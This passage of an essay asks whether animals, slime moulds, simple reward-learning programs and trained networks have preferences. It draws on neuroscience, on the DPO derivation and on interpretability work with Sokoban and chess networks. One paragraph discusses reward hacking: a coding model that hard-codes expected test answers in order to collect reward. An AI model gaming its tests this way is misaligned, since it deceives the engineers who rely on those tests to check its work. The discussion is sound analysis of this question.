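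They also cite a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That response looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues similarly found in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019) that many neurons encoded the difference in value between two options once the second had appeared.

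However, a signal that changes with context can still carry a stable value. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, neurons that track the value of an offer adjust to the range of offers. If a neuron reaches its maximum activity at two drops, one drop raises its activity halfway to that maximum. If offers go up to ten drops, one drop raises it only a tenth of the way. But changing the range didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so the rest of the circuit must correct for the adjustment.

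Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode value on a common scale, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this with new combinations of pictures.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, went beyond correlation by passing very weak electric currents through this part of the brain in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two offers of juice, one after the other, in about 400 trials a session. In 42 sessions the current came during the second offer, on half of the trials in which the monkey had a real choice. Its choices became more erratic on those trials, but the rate at which it traded one juice for the other stayed about the same. In 49 other sessions the current came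 during the first offer and didn't make choices more erratic. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current disrupted the comparison without changing the values. The monkeys didn't slow down or make more errors, which suggests that they hadn't lost interest.

This makes it much more likely that the neurons help produce choices, at least in monkeys that have had a lot of practice with juices. In rats, however, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the region and found no change in how the animals chose between goods. Earlier work on the outer part had found no change either. The method worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. Ballesta and colleagues report that switching the region off in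 mice made the animals fall back on habits such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal needs for predicting outcomes it hasn't directly experienced. Values might then be just one of the things the region helps to predict. They could also be represented elsewhere, since *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions carry value signals and that interfering with those regions also affects decisions. So the rat results count more against the idea that a single region represents value than against the idea that the brain represents values at all.

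### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals often learn a policy directly. They illustrate this with the actor-critic model, a learning method that some neuroscientists think the brain uses. The critic predicts how much reward the situation as a whole will bring. The actor stores a tendency to take each action, which increases when the action turns out better than the critic predicted and decreases when it turns out worse.

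Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to pull them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal always pulls the third lever. The fourth lever is just as good, but the animal's tendency to pull it is the same as its tendency to pull the first, so nobody could work out the levers' values from these tendencies.

Some human choices seem not to rely on a stored value for each option. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair. People tended to choose the one that sometimes brought punishment. If they had stored a value for each option, they should have chosen the one that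 sometimes brought a reward. The result makes sense if they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other within each pair.

The thin sense of evaluation might still cover the actor's tendencies, which are comparative and influence choice. But nothing in the actor represents how good a lever is, and the critic assesses only the whole situation. The behavioural account fits the lever case easily, because always pulling the third lever is consistent with an ordering. It fits Palminteri's subjects less easily. Their choices could match an ordering that ranks some punishments above some rewards, but hardly anyone would expect the subjects to keep to that ordering once they were told what the options did.

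People can also compare options without giving any of them an overall value. Someone looking for a flat might pick the cheapest, or the one that is best on the most attributes. When experimenters let people uncover information piece by piece, people tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, instead of examining one option at a time. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence against the view that the brain computes a total value for each option and then compares the totals. It isn't evidence against comparison, because Hausman requires only that the process end in a ranking, and someone who compares flats one attribute at a time may well have a ranking by the time she chooses.

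### Rats on a budget

Thoma's case for generality relies partly on animals, whose choices sometimes fit consumer theory surprisingly well. John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green collected many of the experiments in a 1995 book. In some, a rat had a fixed number of lever presses a day to divide between two drinks, root beer and Collins mix (a sweet, lemony mixer). The experimenters changed how much of each drink a press delivered, which was equivalent to changing its price.

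Suppose a rat has 300 presses and gets 0.05 ml of either drink for each. It takes 11 ml of root beer and 4 ml of Collins mix. The experimenters then double the number of presses needed for each ml of root beer and halve the number for Collins mix. The original basket now takes 440 + 40 = 480 presses, so they give the rat 480. If it switched to 12 ml of root beer and nothing else, it would violate the weak axiom, because it could have had that basket for 240 presses before the change and did not choose it. The same is true of any basket with more than 11 ml of root beer that it can now get with 480 presses. Real rats instead drank more Collins mix. In experiments with pigeons that pecked a key for grain, the experimenters cut the grain per peck and made up the difference with free grain. The birds generally pecked less, as textbook economics predicts for workers.

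Results like these are weaker evidence of a ranking than they seem. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that people who spend their money at random will also buy less of a good, on average, when its price goes up. A rat that picked at random among the baskets that used up its presses would average 7.5 ml of root beer on the first budget and 6 ml on the second. To tell a ranking from random spending, experimenters have to check whether individual animals keep satisfying the axioms as prices change, not just whether demand falls.

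An animal that passes every such test might still be following a learned policy rather than comparing the options by value. For a behaviourist, passing is enough for the rat to prefer one basket to the other. On the evaluative account, whether it has a preference depends on what its brain does as it chooses between the levers, which demand curves can't show.

### The slime mould and the third food

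*Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould, is a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It likes oatmeal and avoids light. In a 2011 study, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman cut pieces from well-fed and starved moulds. Each piece became a new individual, which they let choose between foods. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the foods as three strengths of oatmeal, each either lit or in the dark. The well-fed moulds chose strong oatmeal in the dark most often and weak oatmeal in the light least often. The starved ones were more willing to accept light for strong oatmeal. When the moulds had two foods to choose from, their choices were transitive.

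Adding a third food changed how slime moulds chose between the first two. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that the moulds split evenly between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light. Latty and Beekman then added 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, which is clearly worse than the 3 per cent. Few moulds chose it, but about 80 per cent now chose the 3 per cent oatmeal and about 20 per cent the 5 per cent.

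We can't explain this by supposing that each mould has its own strict ordering and that half of them rank the 3 per cent food higher. A mould that ranks the 5 per cent food higher would have no reason to switch to the 3 per cent food when a third food is added. Some moulds might switch to the third food, but the share choosing the 3 per cent food couldn't rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Biologists use the term regularity for the requirement that adding an option never increases the share choosing an existing one. A behaviourist could say instead that every mould is indifferent between the two main foods and that the third affects how it breaks ties. This is consistent with each mould having an ordering, since Arrow's conditions are about which options an agent would be willing to take, not how often it takes them. But the ordering then leaves out how often the moulds choose each food, which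 is what the experiment measured.

Animals with brains don't reliably do better than the slime mould. Bateson and colleagues (2002) report that grey jays and honeybees violated transitivity in earlier experiments, and that all four hummingbirds in another experiment violated regularity. Bateson (2002) found that starlings violated neither overall, although they favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when a third option was present. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, colonies of one kind of house-hunting ant can avoid the slime mould's pattern in some situations. Hemingway (2021) reports that a poor third option can also sway frogs and fish, and says that the conditions that produce the effect are still not well understood.

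Some of these violations may be sensible. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can still choose intransitively, because the options in front of it indicate what it is likely to find soon. Luce and Raiffa's diner similarly learned something about the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu. In such cases the animal may have a consistent ranking of outcomes, and the mistake is in how the experimenter has described its options.

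A group can also choose well without any member comparing all the options. A honeybee swarm choosing a new home faces sites that differ in about twenty ways that matter. As Hayden and Niv describe it, a scout typically checks only three or four, and not very accurately. If she likes a site, she advertises it to other bees, and support for the sites builds up as a race. An observer could find signals in the swarm that increase with a site's quality, even though no bee has ranked the sites.

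The slime mould seems to use a similarly simple method. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, let it explore two strips with different amounts of food along them and compared its behaviour with ten possible rules. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) explains that under the rule that fitted best, the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of rewards already found there. After six rewards on the left and two on the right, the mould would go left three quarters of the time. This rule works nearly as well as the best possible strategy, and it needs no central calculation because each part of the cell only has to respond to the food nearby.

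Each part of the cell pulses faster near food or moisture and slower near light or certain salts, and the mould flows towards the faster pulses. The pulses therefore put very different things on a single scale of attraction and repulsion, which is what neuroscientists were looking for in monkeys. This might make the pulses an evaluation in the thin sense, even though the mould's choices violate regularity. But the pulses also move the mould, so it isn't clear that they stand for how good the oatmeal is, any more than a rolling ball's speed stands for how good it would be to reach the bottom of the hill.

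## What reward and utility functions do inside an optimizer

It is hard to tell whether a slime mould's pulses stand for how good the oatmeal is, because nobody has the mould's design. We can read the code of a short program, and four such programs are enough to show that mechanisms that compare values can produce the same choices as mechanisms that don't.

### Four programs and two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives 1 point per pull and the right one gives nothing. All four programs end up pulling the left lever nearly every time.

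The lookup table has a single entry, "pull the left lever", and stores no numbers. An engineer could write it by hand, or generate many tables at random and keep the one that scores highest.

The value learner stores an estimate of each lever's reward. It pulls the lever with the higher estimate, apart from an occasional random pull, and then moves the pulled lever's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. The left lever's estimate starts at 0, rises to 0.1 and then 0.19, and approaches 1, while the right lever's stays at 0.

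The gradient learner runs an algorithm called the gradient bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. It also stores a number for each lever, H(left) and H(right), and reinforcement learning researchers call these numbers "preferences". A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(left) = e^H(left) / (e^H(left) + e^H(right)).

Only the gap between the two numbers matters here. If both are 0, the program pulls each lever half the time. After each pull, it compares the payoff R with a baseline b, which is the average payoff so far. If it pulled the left lever, then

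H(left) rises by α(R − b)(1 − p(left)),

H(right) falls by α(R − b)p(right),

where α is the step size. Let both numbers be 0, the step size 0.1, the payoff 1 and the baseline 0.5. Then H(left) rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and H(right) falls by the same amount. The numbers are now +0.025 and −0.025, and the chance of pulling the left lever has gone up from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. If the program had pulled the right lever instead, the payoff of 0 would have been below the baseline, and the numbers would have moved in exactly the same way.

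The gap keeps growing with more practice, and at +2.5 and −2.5 the program pulls the left lever 99.3 per cent of the time. Like the actor's tendencies in Hayden and Niv's lever example, these numbers don't estimate rewards. If the levers gave rewards of 1 and 0.9, the value learner's estimates would settle at 1 and 0.9, while the gradient learner could still reach +2.5 and −2.5 after roughly ten times as many pulls.

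The planner has a model of the machine and a utility function. Suppose its model assigns a 95 per cent chance that the left lever is the one that gives a point, and a 5 per cent chance that it is the right. Getting a point has a utility of 1, and getting none has a utility of 0. The planner computes an expected utility of 0.95 for the left lever and 0.05 for the right, so it pulls the left.

### What changes when the payoffs change

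If we add 100 to every payoff, the levers return 101 and 100. The planner's utilities also rise by 100, and the gradient learner's baseline rises with the payoffs to 100.5.

| Program | Numbers for left and right, payoffs 1 and 0 | Numbers for left and right, payoffs 101 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | none | none |
| Value learner | 1 and 0 | 101 and 100 |
| Gradient learner | 2.5 and −2.5 after some practice | 2.5 and −2.5 after the same practice |
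| Planner | 0.95 and 0.05 | 100.95 and 100.05 |

All four programs still favour the left lever. The value learner's estimates rise by 100 because they are estimates of payoffs. The gradient learner uses only the difference between the payoff and the baseline, which is still 101 − 100.5 = 0.5, so the shift doesn't change its tendencies.

The baseline has to change with the payoffs. If it stayed at 0.5 and the gradient learner pulled the right-hand lever first, the payoff of 100 would exceed the baseline by 99.5. One update would move the numbers to −4.975 and +4.975, and the program would then pull the right-hand lever, which is the worse one, more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

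The programs behave differently if the engineer announces that the levers have swapped payoffs and enters this into the planner's model. The planner switches to the right lever on its next pull. The value learner cannot use the announcement. It keeps pulling the left lever while its estimate for that lever falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.81, and it switches only once occasional random pulls have raised its estimate for the right lever far enough. The gradient learner also has to discover the swap by pulling, and the lookup table never switches.

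Psychologists use a similar test on animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with a drug that made them sick. When they put the lever back, it no longer delivered pellets, and the rats that had been sick pressed it less than the others from the start. These rats had never felt ill after pressing the lever, so a value learner with one estimate for pressing would have kept pressing as before. Adams and Dickinson concluded that the rats connected pressing with pellets and pellets with nausea, as a planner would, although not every psychologist accepts this.

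A behaviourist can count these differences as differences in preference, since they show up in what the programs would choose. But a lookup table with an entry for every possible announcement could also pass the test. Passing it is evidence of a planner mainly because such a table would be enormous, and nobody has a reason to think a rat contains one.

### Where the reward function sits

If the engineer deletes the reward function after training, the lookup table and the gradient learner behave as they did before. The reward function was in the engineer's training script, not in either system, and it determined which lookup table was kept or how much each of the gradient learner's numbers changed.

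The value learner also carries on, using its estimates. The reward function shaped those estimates, but they are now separate from it. If learning has stopped, they will stay at 1 and 0 even if the machine's rewards are swapped. In longer tasks, the estimates also differ from the rewards themselves. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, its value for a mid-game position is an estimate of its chance of winning from there, although the reward for reaching that position is 0.

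The planner can't keep choosing between levers without its utility function, because it uses that function at every choice. It could still predict what each lever will do, but it would have no way to rank the results. It uses its own copy of the function, so if the engineer wanted to reward the left lever but made a typing error in that copy, the planner would follow the error.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people often mistake a reward signal used in training for a utility function. Suppose engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish. In Turner's view, the reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick it up, such as those for recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The reward doesn't represent how good it is to have the rubbish put away, and it doesn't automatically describe what the trained robot values. Turner also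 predicts that systems trained this way won't come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake.

The gradient learner fits the first part of this well, because payoffs enter its code only as multipliers on an update. The prediction needs more support, since the update rule doesn't determine what a large network will compute after millions of updates. A network might learn to predict its own reward and choose actions accordingly if doing so earned more reward during training. The argument doesn't apply to the planner, and Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which have no built-in model of the environment and adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as the gradient learner does.

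Cheating by a language model isn't a clear counterexample, because the cheating alone doesn't show whether the model searched for reward or acted from a learned habit. A coding model may collect the reward by writing the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. Turner replies that such a model has found a solution the engineers didn't intend, but hasn't searched, at the moment of choice, for whatever would get the highest score from its reward model. That distinction is fair, since a habit of writing in test answers could grow in the same way as the gradient learner's habit of pulling left.

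Reward might also be evidence about an agent's real target. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that this target is a hidden quantity, which reward signals help the agent estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may immediately want it less, without first eating one and regretting it. The value learner can't revise its estimates this way, but a planner could if it treated its utility function as a guess that new information can correct.

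### The reward implied by a tuned model

Engineers can also calculate a reward function from a finished model, even if the model doesn't contain one. The best-known method comes from training language models on people's judgements.

In the usual procedure, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train a separate network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people pick. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

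Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They start from a known formula for the best possible policy under this procedure. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let β be the weight of the penalty. The best policy π gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

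r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. That is enough, because the standard model of human raters uses only the difference in reward. It says that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Engineers can therefore put the formula for the reward into this expression and adjust the language model until its probabilities best predict what the raters picked. They do this without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

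The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". To see how much of the reward depends on the reference model, suppose a tuned model gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, and let β be 1.

| Reference model | Tuned model | Implied reward of A minus implied reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | A 80%, B 20% | 1.39 |
| A 80%, B 20% | A 80%, B 20% | 0 |
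| A 90%, B 10% | A 80%, B 20% | −0.81 |

The tuned model gives A four times as often as B in every row, but the implied reward favours A in the top row, neither answer in the middle row, and B in the bottom row. The implied reward measures how tuning changed the model, so we can't infer it from the tuned model's behaviour alone.

The tuned model therefore doesn't need this reward to answer a prompt. It computes only its own probabilities, and it works just as well after the engineers have deleted the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the formula can represent essentially any reward that fits the standard model of raters, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. But the formula also yields a reward for any tuned model, even one tuned on random text, as long as that model and the reference model both give every answer some probability. This is the earlier construction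 for turning any policy into a maximizer, with a reference model added.

The implied reward also doesn't have to match the reward used in training. If the reference is the gradient learner's initial policy, with even odds, and β is again 1, then scores of +2.5 and −2.5 give the two levers implied rewards that differ by 5, while their actual payoffs differ by 1. The formula recovers the true reward only if the model reached the best policy under a penalty of known weight, and the gradient learner had no penalty.

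### Learned values and search in trained networks

A large network that learns the way the gradient learner does could still develop something more like the value learner or the planner inside it. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, and a network can produce such actions by predicting outcomes and comparing them. Researchers have looked for this kind of prediction and comparison inside networks that play games.

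In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

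To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, a classifier was trained to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did much better than ones that saw only the board, and the pushes they predicted joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network started with a route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. By altering the activity that encoded a plan, Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into carrying out a different one.

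*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. Each direction has its own set of units, and high activity in a "down" unit at a square means the network will push a box down from there. Routes grow a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes for the same box survive, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

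This looks like a comparison of values, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the activity resembles a Q function, which estimates the total reward to expect after each action. But the activity leaves out part of the reward. Each step in training subtracts 0.1 points, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the activity doesn't reflect length at all. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

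An economist who fitted a utility function to this network's moves would probably include a cost for each step and predict most of the moves well. But the part of the network that chooses between routes doesn't represent such a cost. Taufeeque and colleagues still call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a system that learned in training to pursue goals by its own internal reasoning, and they describe its value function as slightly different from the training reward. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but it is less clear that the network's activity is a value function that omits the step cost rather than a record of which routes are open.

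The chess program Leela Chess Zero offers a cleaner test because it has separate parts for choosing and for evaluating. Its network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. The complete engine is a planner because, in normal play, a search program outside the network explores the moves the policy head favours, uses the value head to rate each position it reaches, and plays the move it has explored most.

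The policy head can also play without the search, by taking its most probable move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that even without search the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does this varies a lot with the position.

But the network doesn't always play the winning move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the policy would choose after each of the network's 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted towards safe moves, and most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice.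 When the researchers altered a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

In 97.0 per cent of these cases, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move that the policy head chose. So the network had learned values that favoured the better move, but its choice didn't follow them. Getting those ratings requires running the network again on the position after each move. The outside search does this, but the policy head has to choose after a single run.

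Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had taught the policy head to play safe in such positions by running the search that produces its training targets. On average, the search put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move, so training on these puzzles would have favoured that move. The puzzles were chosen because the policy head failed them, and on an ordinary set it solved 88.6 per cent. They still show that we can't infer what drives a system's choices from finding accurate values inside it.

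Language models normally have no value head, but they may learn something similar. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The network could do this using less than 1 per cent of the units in a layer, which they call value neurons. When they zeroed the top 1 per cent of units in each of four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time, its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent on average. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6 per cent.

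Zeroing value neurons in one of these layers made little difference to two tests of factual recall, so the damage was not general. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the causal evidence preliminary. Some value neurons may have unusually high activity, and removing those could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

Even if the result holds up, a model can predict success without comparing options, just as a student may sense that an exam is going badly without this affecting what she writes next. To show that a language model uses its value neurons to choose, researchers would have to raise the predicted success of one possible next step and find that the model then takes that step more often. Xu and colleagues do use another group of units, which track whether the latest step raised or lowered the chance of success, to guide a search over possible next steps. But in that search,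 as in Leela's normal play, an outside program compares the options.

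## What each account says about optimizers

We know exactly how the four lever programs work, so any disagreement about whether they have preferences must be about what a preference is. The table applies five accounts to the programs and to a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above that. It assumes that the value learner and the gradient learner are still learning.

| | Behavioural | Dispositional | Functional | Interpretivist | Evaluative, thin sense |
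|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | trivially | no | hardly | very few | no |
| Lookup table | if its entries fit an ordering | no | no | only if it is enormous | no |
| Value learner | yes | yes | doubtful | little gained | yes |
| Gradient learner | yes | yes | no | little gained | yes |
| Planner | yes | yes | yes | yes, if its model is rich | yes |

Several of these verdicts are close calls.

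### Consistent choices

A machine with two levers offers only one menu, and any choice from a single menu fits an ordering. If we add a middle lever and let the engineer lock any of the three, a program's choices can fail the behavioural account's test, which is whether they fit an ordering. There are now four menus with a real choice, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one lever from each. Only 6 of these fit a strict ordering. With four levers, only 24 out of 20,736 do. A program could easily pass the test by luck with three levers but hardly ever with four, so it makes sense to require a fair range of options before crediting anything with preferences.

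On the behavioural account, a program can have preferences without a reward function. For example, an engineer could write a table by hand that favours left, then middle, then right on every menu. Using a reward function to select a program also doesn't guarantee that it has preferences. Suppose the engineer generates tables at random, rewards only what they do when all three levers are open, and keeps one that pulls the left lever. There are eight ways to fill in the entries for the three pairs, and only two fit an ordering with the left lever on top, so three quarters of such tables have no preferences.

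The gradient learner chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its number for each lever. If its numbers for two levers are 2 and 1, it pulls them 73 and 27 per cent of the time. When the engineer unlocks a third lever with the number 0, the shares become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Both original shares fall, but the ratio between them stays the same. If we count the lever it pulls more often as the preferred one, its choices always fit an ordering. Unlike the slime mould, it also never violates regularity.

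A thermostat has only two options, on and off. We can describe it as preferring temperatures nearer 19 degrees, but we could just as easily describe a thermostat wired backwards as preferring extremes.

Guala thinks we know that mice and crabs have preferences because researchers can vary costs and benefits, watch the animals' behaviour change systematically, and find the points at which they are indifferent. He contrasts this with Vince's cocaine habit, which falls outside choice theory if no change in price affects it. The lookup table is like the habit because it pulls the left lever however many points it loses by doing so. If the engineer charges the value learner 1.5 points for each pull of the left lever, each pull brings −0.5. After 11 pulls, its estimate for that lever drops below the right lever's 0, and it switches. At a charge of exactly 1 point, the value learner would become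 indifferent. The gradient learner also switches eventually, and the planner switches as soon as its model includes the charge.

### One goal behind many actions

On the functional account, a preference must combine with beliefs to guide many different actions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a similar idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his view, you want something if you are inclined to do whatever would help achieve it if your beliefs were correct.

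One way to test for this is to give the program false information. If the engineer edits the planner's model to show that the levers have swapped payoffs when they haven't, the planner pulls the right lever and gets nothing. Pulling that lever would have earned the point if the information had been true, so the planner acts as we would expect of something that wants the point. The same utility function would also lead it to take any other action that its model linked to a point, such as pulling a new lever.

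The value learner is harder to classify. Suppose the engineer changes the learner's estimate for the left lever from 1 to −1, and the learner starts pulling the right one. We could say that it now believes the left lever gives poor rewards, or that it has come to dislike the left lever. The same number would represent both the belief and the dislike, so nothing in the program settles which description is right. The distinction is easier to draw in a thermostat, because its temperature sensor and its dial are separate parts. But together they control only one switch, so it is a stretch to call the dial setting a preference. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, think that on a theory like Stalnaker's, a basic reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

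Dietrich and List distinguish models that match only a decision-maker's choices from models that also match the internal processes behind those choices. A utility function fitted to the lookup table's pulls is a model of the first kind, while the planner's own utility function belongs in a model of the second kind.

An interpretivist asks whether treating a program as an agent predicts more than a mechanical description does. For the lookup table it doesn't, because we already know that the table pulls the left lever. The value learner and the gradient learner are nearly as easy to predict from their few stored numbers. Treating a program as an agent does help with a planner that has a rich model. For example, we can predict that a chess engine will take an undefended queen without being able to calculate this from its code. A large network trained in the same way as the gradient learner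 might be just as predictable from its goals. So might a lookup table with an entry for every possible situation, which no functionalist would accept.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the same test but treats the result as evidence. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having one isn't what makes them able to drive. Similarly, if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one. List defines desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings or utilities over such states. He also requires an agent's mental states to make a difference to its actions, meaning that the agent wouldn't have acted without the state and would also have acted in similar circumstances with it. The planner's utility function passes if the planner changes levers when we reverse the function, and follows the payoff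 when we restore the function and move the payoff. The gradient learner's tendencies make a difference to its pulls, but they are tendencies to pull particular levers and don't represent getting a point.

Philosophers disagree about which systems count as agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways as essential to agency, and only the planner has this ability. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not systems that learn from labelled examples, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is for getting something else. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report Butlin's 2024 version of this criterion, which excludes systems that owe their success entirely to their designer's knowledge or to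 a lucky one-off change. This version rules out both the handwritten lookup table and the best of a random batch, but includes both learners.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea notes that if we attribute goals based on patterns in behaviour, those goals are guaranteed to be somewhat coherent, because the attribution depends on a pattern. If goals are real internal representations, they could in principle conflict badly. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. None of the lever programs needs such a mechanism, because none has more than one goal.

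### Whether the gradient learner has a ranking

Hausman's thin sense of evaluation requires only a ranking that influences choices. The value learner's estimates and the planner's expected utilities both meet that requirement. The gradient learner's numbers meet it too, although they aren't estimates of anything, because +2.5 for the left lever and −2.5 for the right place the left lever above the right and cause the pulls. Hausman doesn't require a ranking to be accurate or to rest on good grounds, so the ranking made by the actor in Hayden and Niv's example also counts, even though it places a lever that gives one drop of juice level with one that gives three.

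To exclude the gradient learner, we would have to add Hausman's point that preferences among actions depend on beliefs and on preferences among consequences. The planner clearly fits this description, the gradient learner clearly doesn't, and whether the value learner does depends on whether its estimate of 1 is a belief about the left lever's reward. But this condition requires much more than the thin sense does, and Hausman proposed it for people, who already have beliefs.

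### Representing something as good

In the thick sense, the planner prefers the left lever only if it regards pulling that lever as better. Computing a higher number for the left lever doesn't show that it does, since a weather program may also compute a higher number for one town than for another without regarding rain there as better. The two programs differ in how they use their numbers.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin tries to say which uses of a state matter. The slides are about experiences that feel good or bad, but most of Butlin's conditions don't mention feeling. The state must pick out something happening or imagined, such as an action or a situation. It must also motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as repeating the action or avoiding the situation in future. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should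 feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly. For example, if past conditioning makes you turn left whenever you reach a certain junction, reaching it affects what you do without your having evaluated it.

The gradient learner resembles the driver at the junction. Butlin discusses a network trained by a similar method. The reward arrives after the network has processed an input and changes only how it processes later inputs, so it can't be part of an evaluation of the input that earned it. (The argument doesn't cover networks that take past rewards as input and adjust their next actions accordingly.) A DQN, a network that outputs an estimated value for each action, is closer to the value learner. Butlin thinks its outputs are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation. A better candidate is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that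 rates possible future positions, since its ratings affect which moves the program then chooses. The planner rates imagined outcomes in much the same way.

A preference for an action is supposed to motivate, and it needn't feel like anything. So if the DQN's outputs are like feelings of motivation, they may match a preference well even though they match pleasure poorly.

### Goals and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the best-known case that some existing machines have desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character is a language agent, a language model inside a program that gives it a memory and a planning routine. The program stores the character's goals and observations as English sentences, uses the model to identify important and relevant memories, and then uses it to write a plan for the day. One character,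 whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

On one popular theory of mind, desires are internal states with content that cause behaviour roughly as common sense would predict. The character's stored goal counts as a desire on this theory because it is a sentence, which has content, and it led to the invitations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the character also has desires on dispositional and interpretivist theories, and on the kind of functionalism that takes a desire's role from common sense. They are less sure about self-driving cars, and about language models on their own, which may not have stable enough desires.

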